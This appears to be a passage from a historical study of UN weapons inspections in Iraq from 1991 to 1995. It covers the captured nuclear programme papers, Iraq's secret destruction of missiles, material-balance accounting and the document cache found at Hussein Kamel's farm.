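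Kay's reporting had already caused friction inside the inspectorates because he faxed an account at the end of each day to UNSCOM in New York as well as to Blix in Vienna. On one mission after June this caused a row, and he ignored an order to stop. After the parking-lot standoff, Blix told him he could not go into Iraq again, and Kay left the agency a few months later.

### What the papers recorded

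The IAEA's 27-page first report on the inspection went to the Security Council on 8 October in the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1991).

The key document, now known as the Al Atheer progress report after the plant south of Baghdad, described work on an implosion weapon. In such a weapon, explosives surround a uranium core and compress it hard and evenly enough for a nuclear chain reaction. A small device called an initiator releases neutrons to start the reaction at the right moment. Thorne writes that the Iraqis were developing a polonium-beryllium initiator, had calculated how a simple implosion would behave, and had begun work on the systems for detonating and firing the explosives.

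This mattered because an initiator of this kind, a neutron source designed to go off inside an imploding core, is hard to explain as anything but part of a nuclear bomb. By contrast, Iraq could claim that it had enriched uranium for research, and many states study explosives for ordinary weapons.

The organisation charts and payrolls showed a large, well-organised and well-funded programme. The progress report alone might have been the work of a few ambitious physicists, but together the documents made it very difficult for Iraq to present the weapons work as a sideline.

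The next inspection team compared the PC-3 progress reports with the physical evidence and published its conclusions in the United Nations' *Note du Secrétaire général* (1991). It found that Iraqi scientists had used computer models to test several designs for the core, and had adapted some of the programs to run on IBM personal computers. These computers were not powerful, but according to the team, the available documents showed that experiments had already produced comparable solutions. The reports also mentioned tests of shaped explosive charges in the spring of 1990, probably in a bunker at Al Atheer. At Tuwaitha, inspectors found traces of the type of polonium the initiator would have used.

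The team believed that the Iraqis had done calculations and experiments on a basic weapon but had no working design. Iraq's electronics seemed to lag behind its metallurgy and chemistry, and the inspectors still did not know how good the firing system was.

The team found nothing in the files about a gun-type bomb, which fires one piece of uranium into another. Such a bomb needs more uranium than an implosion weapon, but it is simpler to design and the design work is much easier to hide. The inspectors thought the Iraqis might have felt they understood the design well enough to build one quickly once they had the uranium. If so, they would have had little reason to write much about it. The captured papers were therefore poor evidence that Iraq had done nothing beyond the work they documented.

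### The October admissions

The seventh inspection ran from 11 to 22 October under Perricos, who had led the first team to Tuwaitha in May. He split his 26 inspectors and 13 support staff into three groups, one of which worked only on the weapon. The team visited 18 sites.

Perricos put his main questions in writing because the inspectors had learned that spoken questions did not get explicit answers. A letter was also harder to take back than a late-night remark by Jaffar. Even written questions had to be worded very carefully, since the officials answered exactly what they had been asked.

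On 14 October, after what the United Nations report calls persistent questioning, Iraq acknowledged that it had carried out research and studies on a nuclear weapon. The team attached Iraq's letter to its report as confirmation of the September documents and the IAEA's conclusions. On 21 October Iraq admitted that it had built Al Atheer to serve the weapons programme as well as to develop materials, something it had always denied. It then supplied an organisation chart for PC-3 showing that thousands of people had worked there.

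Each admission came with an explanation that kept something back.

| Subject | What the inspectors had | What Iraq said |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of PC-3 | Progress reports on the core, the explosives and the initiator | It was preparing the technical basis for a political decision that nobody had taken |
| Al Atheer | Furnaces and machine tools for working uranium, and an explosives bunker too advanced for its stated use | Materials research and, from 21 October, weapons work if the leadership decided on it |
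| Detonators developed at Al Qa Qaa | Documents linking the project to PC-3 | They were for bolts to separate the stages of a space rocket |
| Lithium enrichment, useful for more advanced bombs | Reports that all bore a top-secret marking | It was general research, kept secret because outsiders would have misunderstood it |

Iraq's claim that it had made no political decision to build a bomb was hard to disprove. A government can spend years and a great deal of money on a bomb without signing an order for one, and the inspectors had no such document. But the claim was a weak defence, because the thousands of staff and purpose-built plant show that someone with a large budget had decided to get most of the way to a bomb.

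The seventh team noted that almost everything in Iraq's account of the weapon itself could have come from published literature. The eighth team arrived on 11 November. According to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1991) on that inspection, Iraq's answers were vague and general, especially when the questions were based on the PC-3 reports. When the team asked about a gun-type weapon, Iraq replied that its scientists had read that this type needed more material and had therefore concentrated on implosion. When the team asked about the size of the explosion, Iraq quoted the published figure for the Nagasaki bomb.

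On a later visit, Gallucci asked an Iraqi official whether Iraq had shown the inspectors all its centrifuge equipment, and the official said it had. Gallucci then produced German records of exports that Iraq had not declared. After briefly conferring with his colleagues, the official offered to take him to the equipment the next day. Gallucci suggested that they stop playing games, and the official told him that this was "not a cooperative endeavor".

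The October admissions fit this pattern, but the documents were not the only cause. The seventh team also inspected the buildings at Al Atheer in detail, and the Council had just threatened force over the parking-lot standoff. The inspectors learned from the documents which questions to ask, so Perricos could ask what a particular test had been for rather than whether Iraq had a weapons programme.

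### What stayed missing

The inspectors never said exactly what Iraq had removed from the papers it took on 23 September. The pages Gallucci had sent out earlier that day could have replaced only part of what was missing.

The larger loss was the record of what Iraq had bought abroad. The IAEA wanted it so it could trace suppliers and check whether Iraq had declared all its imported equipment. In November the inspectors were still translating the PC-3 papers, but they seemed to contain little about purchases. The United Nations report on the eighth inspection concluded that Iraq had removed most of its procurement records and presumably destroyed them. Iraq may have hidden some of them instead, since it handed over a large cache of weapons documents in 1995.

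The equipment carried some of the same information, which the Iraqis were also removing. They had taken off manufacturers' name tags and filed off serial numbers. The seventh team found purchase details on one machine in October, but someone had painted over them by the time the eighth team saw it in November.

Inspectors could rebuild part of the record with information from suppliers. One large foundry in western Europe gave the IAEA a drawing of six iron pieces it had made for Iraq's state electricity establishment. It also described an order from a European company for 28 more, some of them identical. The team concluded that these were parts for the magnets at Tarmiya and that the company had been a middleman. This approach worked only when the IAEA could identify a supplier and the supplier cooperated. Kay found that companies refused to help unless their own government had sent the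 inspectors to them.

Inspectors could not request foreign copies of records for work that Iraq did entirely at home. The plainest case is the lithium laboratory at Tuwaitha, which bombs had destroyed. When the seventh team asked for the laboratory's papers, officials said the bombing had destroyed those too. The team went to the office building where the staff had kept them. Its windows were damaged, but the inspectors thought every file inside should have survived.

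## Weapons destroyed in secret without records, July 1991

In early July 1991, UNSCOM inspectors supervised the destruction of 48 long-range missiles that Iraq had declared. In the middle of the month, Iraqi crews secretly began destroying another 85 that Iraq had not declared. The inspectors could account for the 48 from their own records, but they spent six years trying to account for the other 85.

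UNSCOM believed that Tariq Aziz's committee, formed two days after the chase at Falluja, ordered the secret destruction. According to UNSCOM's *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999), a report on what inspectors had been able to verify, the committee wanted to prevent anyone from later establishing exactly what had been destroyed.

Iraq described its motives differently, according to *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003), a working paper by UNMOVIC, the UN body that replaced UNSCOM. Officials said that in early July Hussein Kamel had ordered the destruction to get rid of items that would "complicate matters and prolong the process with UNSCOM", and that they had not meant to mislead anyone.

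Part of this is believable. Iraq could have added the 85 missiles to the 48 that inspectors were already destroying, but it would have had to admit that its April declaration was false. If it wanted to get rid of the weapons without admitting this, it had a reason to destroy them secretly. That does not explain why officials also kept some equipment from being destroyed and hid it.

### The admission of March 1992

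Iraq admitted the destruction about nine months later, after UNSCOM indicated that it had evidence of retained weapons. UNMOVIC's *Compendium of Iraq's Proscribed Weapons Programmes* (2007) reports that Iraq admitted destroying more than 24,000 chemical munitions and 92 missiles, presumably the 85 imported ones and seven that Iraq had built.

Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who headed UNSCOM from 1997, later showed the Security Council how much Iraq had withheld. The figures below come from Butler (1998), *Amb. Richard Butler's Presentation to the UN Security Council*. "Special" warheads are those for chemical or biological agents.

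| Weapon | Declared in 1991 | Kept back |
|---|---|---|
| Operational missiles | 48 | 85 |
| Conventional missile warheads | 18 | 83 |
| Special missile warheads | 30 | 45 |
| Operational launchers | 5 | 9 |
| Chemical munitions, filled and empty | 38,000 | 46,000 |
| Biological weapons | 0 | All |

The figure for chemical munitions is almost double the one in the *Compendium*. Iraq revised its declarations several times, which may explain some of the difference.

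The secret destruction breached Resolution 687 from the start because no inspectors supervised it, and some of it took place after Resolution 707 banned such destruction on 15 August 1991. Iraq said it had destroyed missile fuel in August and September, and it eventually dated the destruction of five launchers to October.

In November 1997 Iraq told the Security Council that the destruction had been "carried out entirely unrecorded", because nobody had foreseen a need to prove it. But in November 1995 Iraq had given UNSCOM inventories of the destroyed missiles and engine components. It had also offered a few pages from an army officer's diary as evidence that it had destroyed 157 biological bombs. Another page of the diary contradicted Iraq's account of which agent had gone into which warhead, and Iraq said the rest of the diary had recently been destroyed.

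Iraq also risked raising new questions when it produced records. The missile inventory it gave UNSCOM listed the seven Iraqi-built missiles along with the 85 imports. Iraq said the seven were for training, but inspectors found no trace of them among thousands of fragments. Iraq then said it had secretly removed the remains. The question of the seven missiles was still open when inspections ended.

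### How a material balance works

A material balance compares what a state made or imported with what it used, lost or destroyed. Anything left over should still exist. UNSCOM's best example covered the 819 Soviet-designed Scud missiles that Iraq had imported.

| Event | Missiles | Left over | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imported | 819 | 819 | Supplier's delivery data and serial numbers |
| Used before 1980, for example in training | 8 | 811 | Iraqi documents |
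| Fired in the war with Iran, 1980–1988 | 516 | 295 | Iraqi documents, with outside confirmation of some firings |
| Used in tests, 1985–1990 | 69 | 226 | Iraqi documents, with outside confirmation of some firings |
| Fired in the Gulf War, 1991 | 93 | 133 | Iraqi documents, with outside confirmation of nearly all firings |
| Destroyed under supervision, July 1991 | 48 | 85 | UNSCOM's own verification |
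| Destroyed in secret, July and October 1991 | 85 | 0 | Iraqi documents and the remains of 83 engines |

The zero balance proves nothing by itself, because a state can make any account balance by declaring that it destroyed whatever is left. Iraq's claim to have destroyed the remaining 85 missiles became credible only when UNSCOM dug up the wreckage in 1996 and 1997 and laboratories identified engines from 83 of them. In November 1997 UNSCOM's members said they were satisfied that 817 of the 819 missiles were effectively accounted for.

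The balance still depended heavily on Iraq's records of the war with Iran. If Iraq had overstated how many missiles it fired in that war, it could have kept the difference. The US Department of Defense cites a 1992 statement by the Director of Central Intelligence that Iraq retained "perhaps hundreds" of missiles, and his successor's estimate of 100 to 200. Inspectors had destroyed 48 missiles and found the engines of 83 more. If Iraq had kept 100 to 200 imported Scuds, between a seventh and more than a quarter of the entries for the other 688 would have been false. This is hard to believe given the outside confirmation, though the intelligence chiefs made their estimates before the excavations.

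After the 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, the US-led team that searched for Iraq's weapons, recovered an Iraqi count listing 816 of the 819 missiles. The group could not fully account for two of the other three.

### When an entry rests on the state's word

The fuel account for the same missiles also balances exactly. Iraq declared that it had imported 818 tonnes of the main fuel, used 661 tonnes in launches and engine tests, and destroyed 137 tonnes in secret. UNSCOM supervised the destruction of the remaining 20 tonnes.

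Iraq supplied no documents for the 137 tonnes, and spilled or burned fuel, unlike a missile engine, leaves no numbered parts to dig up. Without that entry, Iraq could have had anywhere from 0 to 137 tonnes left. Since it had imported about a tonne per missile, the upper figure would be enough for more than a hundred launches. Even this range assumes that Iraq imported 818 tonnes, which it had not documented either. Iraq's account of the oxidiser, the chemical that makes the fuel burn, also had an unsupported entry, for 407 of 2,895 tonnes.

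Iraq had also changed its story about the fuel. In 1991 and 1992 it said the tanks at the destruction site had been empty. When inspectors later tried to account for the fuel, Iraq said nearly half the tanks had been full.

Iraq could use this fuel only in Scud-type missiles, so UNSCOM reasoned that if Iraq had kept fuel, it had probably kept missiles. An unsupported entry in the fuel account therefore cast doubt on the missile account, even though the evidence for the missile account was much better.

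The gap was larger for chemical munitions. Iraq said it had secretly destroyed 29,662, according to figures from the Center for Nonproliferation Studies. UNSCOM accepted the destruction of about 13,660 but could not account for 15,900 empty munitions that Iraq said it had melted. UNSCOM did not try to balance production against destruction for biological weapons because it had no firm figures for either.

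### Al Alam and the major's villa

UNSCOM tested Iraq's account of the secret destruction most closely for Project 1728, which tried to copy the Scud engine. Iraq said ten semi-trailers had carried undamaged components to the Tikrit area, north of Baghdad, in July 1991. After about a week, officials decided to blow up nine of the loads at Al Alam, a dry riverbed, and sent the tenth to a hiding place near Baghdad.

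Overhead images of Al Alam from 1 to 7 July showed more than 100 vehicles. In the briefing text published by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, UNSCOM said that the vehicles stayed until 18 July and that it saw no destruction there until 22 July, after the vehicles had dispersed.

Iraq never explained the other 90 or so vehicles. When UNSCOM asked for checkpoint records and vehicle logs, Iraq said it had none. Inspectors searched offices in the Tikrit region and found no papers on a movement of that size. They learned that convoys controlled by Special Security could travel without documents and pass through checkpoints unhindered.

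The images are good evidence that Iraq's account was incomplete. The date is also suspicious, because the vehicles were there within days of the chase at Falluja. But the images do not show what was in the vehicles. The vehicles may have held more missile equipment, other banned items or ordinary army stores, so their number does not establish how much Iraq diverted.

The evidence for the tenth load is stronger. In July 1991 Izzadin al-Majid, a major in the Special Republican Guard, received a shipment of missile production tools and components that officials had diverted from the secret destruction. On his superiors' orders, he hid it at his private villa in Abu Ghraib. The Special Republican Guard collected it in March 1992, the same month that Iraq told UNSCOM it had destroyed its remaining banned weapons the previous summer.

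Iraq did not declare any of this. UNSCOM learned of it from the major and others who had taken part, and Iraq said only afterward that Hussein Kamel had ordered the deception and that the material had come from Al Alam. In July 1998 senior officials conceded that Iraq had misled UNSCOM for the previous two years about the destruction of the engine components.

The villa proves that Iraq used the destruction as cover for keeping some equipment, but not that Iraq still had it in 1998. Iraq said it had secretly destroyed the diverted engine parts between March and May 1992, again without inspectors present.

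### The orders and minutes UNSCOM asked for

If the committee had ordered the destruction, UNSCOM expected there to be papers. It repeatedly asked Iraq for:

- high-level directives from April and May 1991 on misleading the inspectors
- directives setting up groups to hide material, including Special Republican Guard orders assigning named people
- situation reports on the events at Abu Ghraib and Falluja in June 1991
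- the presidential directive of 30 June or 1 July on cooperation with the inspectors
- the order forming the committee on 30 June, with its minutes, directives and resolutions
- the orders for the secret destruction and any memoranda on its purpose
- the report of any investigation into Hussein Kamel's defection and the documents found at his farm in 1995

Iraq answered that none of these existed. Butler asked the Council whether it could believe that nobody had told the president's office in writing about such a crucial decision.

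UNSCOM had good reason to doubt the answer, because Iraq had often said that documents no longer existed, but inspectors later found them or Iraq produced them. However, people hiding weapons have reason to give orders orally, and the convoys that needed no papers suggest that the security services had arrangements to avoid leaving records. Some of the documents on the list, perhaps the situation reports, probably existed, while others may never have been written.

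### Digging, suppliers and interviews

Without the papers, inspectors looked for other evidence. Excavation worked well for the imported missiles, because their engines were sturdy and the supplier had provided serial numbers, but badly for engine components that Iraq had blown up, dug up again and melted.

Inspectors recovered 11 tonnes at Al Alam in 1997, and Iraq collected another 2.2 tonnes there in 1998. In June 1998 Butler said Iraq claimed to have destroyed about 100 tonnes at the site. The 1999 report, using information Iraq supplied in July 1998, gave the claimed quantity as 35 tonnes. Butler's figure may have been the total for all sites, which the 1999 report puts at about 108 tonnes. The recovered share rose from about an eighth to more than a third mainly because the declared quantity had fallen. Iraq said that local residents had taken 6 tonnes and that its own crews had dug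 up 15 tonnes in 1992 to melt down.

When inspectors found too little at the burial sites, Iraq said it had melted the missing parts, and when they then found too little melted metal, it said it had dumped parts in rivers. By 1999 Iraq had shown UNSCOM 91 ingots weighing 89 tonnes, more than the 77 tonnes it claimed to have melted. But only 24 of the ingots showed signs of engine parts, and the same foundries were also melting other material at the time.

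Iraq also tampered with the sites. In April 1992 it showed inspectors what it said were the remains of 45 chemical warheads, and they counted 43 nose cones. Iraq later admitted planting about 25 of them to hide that 25 of the 45 had been biological. In August 1997 inspectors found warhead fragments at a place Iraq had not declared. Iraq said a farmer had dug them up elsewhere, carried them a kilometre and reburied them two metres deep. Six months later it admitted that the place was a separate destruction site.

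Suppliers could confirm what Iraq had bought but not what it had done with the goods. Iraq said it had imported 34 turbo pumps, which force fuel into a missile engine, but the supplier's records showed 35. Documents also showed that the pumps had arrived six months after Iraq claimed to have started using them in tests. In other cases UNSCOM was still waiting for governments to reply, and there was no supplier to ask about parts made in Iraq.

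Interviews exposed the villa, but in other cases witnesses repeated a prepared story. Butler said that for six years Iraq coached its personnel to support a false account of how it had destroyed missile launchers at Bismayah in July 1991. UNSCOM had the Iraqis point out the spots, marked them with crosses visible from the air and compared the locations with photographs from that July. The photographs showed no destruction, and in August 1997 Iraq changed the date it gave from July to October. In September 1997, UNSCOM asked why Iraq had needed the missile equipment it hid, and Aziz, in front of Butler, ordered the Iraqi experts not to discuss it.

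### What missing records can prove

A state that still has banned weapons will withhold the records that would reveal them. A state that destroyed its weapons in secret may have no records to show. How far the absence of records should change an inspector's mind depends on how much likelier it is in one case than in the other:

odds after = odds before × (chance of no records if the state kept weapons ÷ chance of no records if it destroyed them secretly)

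As an example with invented numbers, suppose an inspector thinks there is a 50 percent chance that Iraq kept weapons, and expects records to be missing 90 percent of the time if it did and 80 percent of the time if it did not. Finding the records missing would then raise that chance only to 53 percent.

Iraq's proven lies are stronger evidence that it kept banned weapons, because a government with none left would have had less need to lie. But such a government could still lie to protect officials who had deceived the inspectors or to hide how far its programmes had got. UNSCOM noted that the secret destruction concealed some of Iraq's technical achievements. Searches after 2003 found no stockpile of banned weapons.

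In August 1998 Iraq demanded that UNSCOM either show that Iraq still had banned items or declare that it had met its obligations. UNSCOM refused because the Security Council had required Iraq to make disclosures and the inspectors only to verify them, and because Iraq controlled the most important information. If inspectors had to prove that weapons remained, a state could benefit from destroying its records.

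Iraq's complaint still had some merit, because a state that has destroyed both its weapons and the evidence cannot produce that evidence, even if it later wants to cooperate. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* acknowledges that Iraq was left trying to prove a negative, which it calls a "mission impossible" in many cases. But Iraq had largely caused this problem itself, because supervised destruction would have given it the proof it needed.

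By 2003 UNMOVIC had sorted about 100 open issues into 29 groups in a working paper and suggested what Iraq could do to resolve each group. This was partly to protect Iraq from new demands once it had met the original ones. UNMOVIC accepted that some questions might never have a satisfactory answer, and suggested that long-term monitoring could then provide some of the missing confidence.

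## The hidden archive and the chicken farm, 1991 to 1995

Until August 1995, Iraq told UNSCOM that it had no weapons records left to hand over because in 1991 it had ordered officials to destroy them all. UNSCOM asked for evidence of the order and never got any. In a United Nations report that October, UNSCOM explained that it found the claim hard to believe because Iraq had spent billions of dollars on its weapons programmes, and work on that scale leaves too much paper to destroy completely. By then, Iraq had dropped the claim and led inspectors to a chicken farm with more than half a million pages of documents on it.

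### Iraq's account of the hiding

Iraq then changed its story and said that officials had run a programme from April 1991 to February 1993 to hide documents from the inspectors, destroy duplicate sets and copy papers onto microfiche (sheets of film holding many miniature pages). Hussein Kamel had supposedly ordered this without telling the rest of the leadership, and the papers at his farm were the result. UNSCOM summarised this version in a 1998 briefing to the Security Council, reproduced in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Iraq Documents* (2008).

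Officials had given some details within weeks of the find. In the summer of 1991, they said, a "high authority" told the directors of weapons sites to protect their "important documents", which the directors took to mean papers on production technology. The directors had very little time to pack. They gave the boxes to men from the special security organisations, who issued no written orders or receipts.

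Inspectors had no receipts to check the boxes at the farm against, so they had to rely on the people who had packed the archive to say what went into it. Staff from the missile projects said they had picked out only the most important papers, so the archive was never a full record of the programmes.

The starting date fits the Al Atheer directive of 4 April 1991, but a paper from the Al-Farouk factory conflicts with the rest of Iraq's chronology. The factory had made fixed and mobile launchers for the Al Hussein, Iraq's longer-range version of the Scud. Iraq had said every plant in the Scud project gathered its papers by September 1991 and gave them to Kamel's representatives to destroy no later than October.

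The paper, which a UNSCOM team obtained in March 1998, refers to a meeting on 20 February 1993. At the meeting, the factory promised to make sure that no official documents related to UNSCOM's work remained on its premises or at any establishment it dealt with. It would move documents to "alternative sites" and destroy "soiled" ones, except for the papers of its commercial section.

UNSCOM read "alternative sites" as a euphemism for hiding places. Al-Farouk chose these papers because they concerned UNSCOM, though a factory can have innocent reasons to store papers elsewhere, such as fear of air raids. By Iraq's account, Al-Farouk should have had no such papers left to move after October 1991.

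The paper is still consistent with the wider story. Iraq said the hiding programme ended in February 1993, so the paper may record one of the programme's last steps. UNSCOM's description of the paper does not show who gave the order, so it cannot establish whether Kamel acted alone.

The exception for commercial papers interested UNSCOM because contracts, which it used to trace imports, had been among its most useful documents.

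UNSCOM also argued in the briefing that some documents could be banned items in themselves, since a manual for making chemical weapons would help Iraq make them again. This argument would partly fill a gap in the 1991 resolutions, which protected equipment more clearly than documents. If a manual counted as part of a weapons programme, Iraq had to hand it over and could not burn it without supervision. The argument is strong for recipes and blueprints but weak for invoices and minutes, because nobody could use those to make weapons.

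### From Kamel's flight to the farm

In the summer of 1995 Iraq thought sanctions might soon end. Ekeus reported in June that UNSCOM had achieved most of what it needed on missiles and chemical weapons. On 1 July Iraq admitted for the first time that it had run an offensive biological weapons programme, but denied putting any of the agents into weapons. Later that month Saddam Hussein threatened to stop cooperating unless the Security Council moved towards lifting sanctions, and his foreign minister set a deadline of 31 August. Tariq Aziz repeated the threat to Ekeus in Baghdad on 5 August.

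Kamel left Baghdad on 7 August and reached Amman, Jordan, the next day. This probably explains why UNSCOM dates his flight to 8 August, as does the Iraq Inquiry's *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*, part of a British public inquiry into the 2003 war. The Iraq Survey Group's *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004) dates his request for asylum to 9 August and suggests that he may have left mainly because of a feud with Saddam's son Uday. Ekeus had just returned to New York on 7 August when he received a message from Aziz that the deadline was serious.

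On 13 August General Amer Rashid, the oil minister and a former head of the MIC, invited Ekeus to return. He wrote that Kamel had ordered technical staff to hide important information from the inspectors and to keep Aziz and Rashid himself uninformed. The IAEA got an identical letter. On 14 August Aziz withdrew the deadline.

On 17 August, Ekeus and Zifferero arrived in Baghdad. That evening Iraq said that just before the Gulf War it had filled 166 bombs and 25 Al Hussein warheads with biological agents. Less than two weeks earlier, it had given Ekeus a supposedly complete declaration that denied this. Over the next two days, it also admitted building its own Scud-type engines.

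On 20 August, as he prepared to leave, Ekeus complained publicly that Iraq had not produced a single document to support these admissions. Shortly afterwards, Rashid asked him to stop at Kamel's farm on the way to the airfield. Ekeus was sceptical, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *How Arms Sleuths Battle Iraqi Deceit*, but he went with eight UN staff. They broke into a locked chicken house, searched through piles of poultry feed and found many metal and wooden boxes. The boxes held papers, microfiches, computer diskettes, videotapes, photographs and some banned missile parts. Ekeus had everything taken to UNSCOM's monitoring centre in Baghdad.

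**22 August.** Ekeus travelled home through Amman and interviewed Kamel there.

Iraq produced the archive two days before Kamel met the inspectors, so he had neither given it to them nor told them where to look. Officials almost certainly produced it because they feared what he might say.

### The interview in Amman

The meeting lasted about three hours. Kamel spoke in Arabic through an interpreter from the Jordanian court while Smidovich, a UNSCOM official, took notes, so the English in UNSCOM/IAEA's *Note for the File* (1995) is not exactly what Kamel said.

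Kamel said that Iraq had destroyed all its biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and its missiles, and that he had ordered the destruction of the chemical weapons himself. But he said Iraq had kept the blueprints it would need to start again, with the nuclear ones on microfiche and the missile ones "in a safe place". He also said that the Special Guards were hiding two Russian missile launchers in the same location as computer disks on the nuclear programme, and that Saddam's son Qusay knew where. When Smidovich asked why anyone would keep launchers without missiles, Kamel called it the first step back to production.

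A Major Ezzeddin joined the meeting late. He was probably the officer who had hidden missile equipment at his villa, and he said that two missile moulds had left his farm in 1992.

Kamel's claim that Iraq had destroyed its weapons deserved considerable weight. He told Ekeus that he would now work against the regime, and a defector with that aim had more to gain by saying that Saddam still had a secret arsenal. Searches after 2003 found no stockpile. Kamel was less reliable on details. He first said that Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons after the inspections began, then seemed to say that it had done so before the inspectors arrived. He also had a reputation to protect, and assured Ekeus that he had taken no part in the regime's wrongdoing.

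Zifferero tested Kamel with a document that was supposedly a letter to him from a member of a special committee. The IAEA had received its first page by fax in April. Kamel said it was a fake and full of mistakes, and Zifferero told him that the agency had reached the same conclusion. The exchange gave the inspectors some reason to trust Kamel on nuclear matters and showed that not every incriminating Iraqi document was real.

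Kamel's most useful remark about the search for records was that MIC staff had instructions to take documents home. He predicted "a new war of searches". Inspectors did find papers in a private home in 2003.

He did not say who had given the instructions. Saddam's presidential secretary, Abed Hamid Mahmud, later told the Iraq Survey Group that it was partly Kamel's own idea. According to Mahmud, Kamel said in 1991 that Iraq need not declare its biological programme and that he would order the scientists to hide all the evidence in their homes. But the group warned that detainees tended to blame people who could not contradict them, and by then Kamel was dead. He had returned to Iraq in February 1996, apparently after being promised a pardon, and members of his clan killed him within days.

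Near the end of the meeting, Kamel listed three "jokes" that Iraq was telling about him: that he was responsible for the failure to disclose the weapons programmes, that he worked for the CIA, and that the documents had been hidden at his farm. He added that Aziz claimed to be in charge one day and blamed Kamel for the concealment the next.

The Iraq Survey Group's findings support Kamel's account of the farm but not of his own responsibility. The group concluded that he and Qusay were both behind the effort to hide the papers, so Iraq was wrong to blame Kamel alone.

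### What the boxes held

Estimates of the size of the cache grew over time. In October 1995, after making an inventory, UNSCOM reported well over half a million pages. The Wisconsin Project's *Iraq Is Still a Threat, U.N. Says* gives 680,000, which is consistent with that. The Christian Science Monitor wrote of more than a million in 1997, and UNSCOM spoke of "millions" in its 1998 briefing. The early figures are probably the best because they are the closest to the inventory. The later ones may include pages on microfiche or may have been rounded up.

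Whatever the number, UNSCOM did not think it had everything.

| Subject | What the papers covered | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Uranium enrichment, the crash programme and work on a warhead | No specific gap in UNSCOM's 1998 list |
| Chemical | The nerve agent VX, equipment imports and help for other weapons programmes | Manuals for making the agents, and most production records |
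| Biological | Research | Any meaningful record of putting agents into weapons |
| Missiles | Scud modification, guidance, engines and a two-stage missile | Drawings showing how to put a complete Scud together |
| Central direction | Nothing from headquarters | Records of the MIC's head office and the Ministry of Defence |

UNSCOM considered the assembly drawings the most important technical drawings, because Iraq could not resume making Scuds without them. The missing chemical manuals had similar value. Any state that meant to restart its programmes would have had good reason to keep both. Barton Gellman, a Washington Post reporter who followed the inspections, concluded in Frontline's *a defector's revelations* that Iraq had usually held back the most important part of each subject.

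Iraqi officials made their most alarming admission of that month, the 166 biological bombs and 25 biological warheads, three days before inspectors received the cache. The cache contained almost nothing that could confirm the admission. Gellman said that the biological papers described only research, while Ekeus told The Christian Science Monitor that they contained very important information on biological weapons testing. Both may be right if the tests were part of developing the agents, but neither account suggests that inspectors could use the papers to count filled bombs.

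The cache was more useful on chemical weapons. UNSCOM's chemical team found evidence in it of a much larger and more advanced VX programme than Iraq had declared, and Iraq acknowledged the programme only when the team confronted it. According to the Iraq Inquiry, the papers also showed that chemical weapons plants had made casings for radiological bombs, which scatter radioactive material, and had supported the biological programme. But the production records covered only seven months of 1988, not the later period when Iraq was working on its more advanced agents.

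Inspectors found some of the missing records that Iraqi officials had been unable to remove. In Yale-UN Oral History's *Rolf Ekeus* (1998), Ekeus said that inspectors entered a collapsed bunker at Muthanna, Iraq's main chemical weapons site, at great risk and dragged out the former director's safe. It held reports on VX production and purchases of the ingredients. He said that Iraq had until then admitted to making 25 grams, and that the reports proved it had made 4,000 kilograms. He dated the find to autumn 1996, but Iraq had acknowledged a much larger programme a year earlier, so he may have misremembered either the date or what Iraq was still denying.

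**Nuclear weapons.** Most of the pages were about the nuclear programme, but how much they added is less clear. The inspectors had held PC-3's progress reports since 1991, and Ekeus said in the oral history that the inspectors had cracked all of the nuclear programme very early on.

The main nuclear revelation of August 1995 was a crash programme that began after the invasion of Kuwait. Iraq planned to use highly enriched uranium fuel that the IAEA was inspecting in a bomb. The French-supplied fuel was already suitable, and Iraq planned to enrich the Russian fuel further. This was presumably the same material that Iraqi officials had willingly shown inspectors in the farmland pits in May 1991. Zifferero told Kamel on 22 August that the Iraqi government had informed the IAEA of the plan, so the inspectors did not need the cache to learn of it.

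Ekeus still valued the papers highly. He said they confirmed the crash programme and showed how far Iraq had got with a nuclear warhead and where it had done the work. His remark about the early success may have referred mainly to uranium enrichment, so the two statements do not necessarily conflict. The confirmation was also useful because Kamel denied in Amman that the government had ordered a crash programme. Without documents, the IAEA would have had to choose between his account and Iraq's.

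The cache probably changed the understanding of Iraq's nuclear program less than that of its chemical program. On the nuclear side, it was most useful for understanding the warhead work, but it left some questions unanswered. In 1998 Ekeus was still uneasy about warhead components that Iraq said it had melted down on oral instructions.

The missile papers appeared to come from four projects, including the one that had tried to copy the Scud engine. In September Iraq also described designs for missiles with a range of up to 3,000 kilometres and a special missile to carry a nuclear device. It had hidden this information for more than four years, and it supported some of its disclosures with further documents.

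UNSCOM told the Security Council in December 1995 that the cache had greatly sped up its work. Without Iraq's admissions and the papers, it would have needed many more inspections and a long investigation of foreign suppliers. UNMOVIC's *Compendium* still drew on the material in 2007.

But the papers also made Iraq's earlier declarations on chemical weapons, biological weapons and missiles useless, so Iraq had to write new ones. When a state withholds records until a crisis, inspectors are likely to reopen questions they had nearly closed.

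### Three aerial images

UNSCOM had photographs of the farm from before and after Kamel's flight, and showed three of them to the Security Council in 1998.

On 26 July 1995, about ten shipping containers stood between two sheds. Iraq said they were for the annual potato harvest. UNSCOM checked images from earlier and later years and found no similar containers.

By 9 August the containers were gone. Many trucks were coming and going, and boxes and crates were stacked near where inspectors later found boxes of similar size.

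On 19 August, the day before Ekeus arrived, no trucks or containers were visible.

The images make the potato story look false, since a yearly harvest should have brought containers every year. They are weaker evidence about who took the containers away. Someone removed them during the two weeks between the first two photographs, and Kamel was in Baghdad for most of that time, so he could have moved them himself before he left. According to the Iraq Inquiry, UNSCOM later reported that the containers had left the farm "shortly before" the handover. The images are consistent with any date from 11 to 25 days before it.

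They are also hard to reconcile with what the inspectors saw at the farm. In its 1995 report, UNSCOM mentioned a number of shipping containers there on 20 August, with miscellaneous equipment inside, and in the 1998 briefing it said it had found biological papers in one of them. If the yard was empty on 19 August, either someone brought the containers there within a day or they were under cover when the photograph was taken.

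UNSCOM asked the Council whether it should keep looking for the "ten missing containers". Some of the containers that inspectors saw on 20 August may have been the same ones, but UNSCOM would have needed serial numbers or clear markings to tell.

### Iraq's story and UNSCOM's theory

The farm manager told inspectors that the Special Security Organization had detained him on 9 August, the date of the photograph showing the trucks. He also said that it had seized the farm and that material arrived at that time. Iraq denied that Special Security had been involved and said the MIC's security staff had arrested him and investigated the farm.

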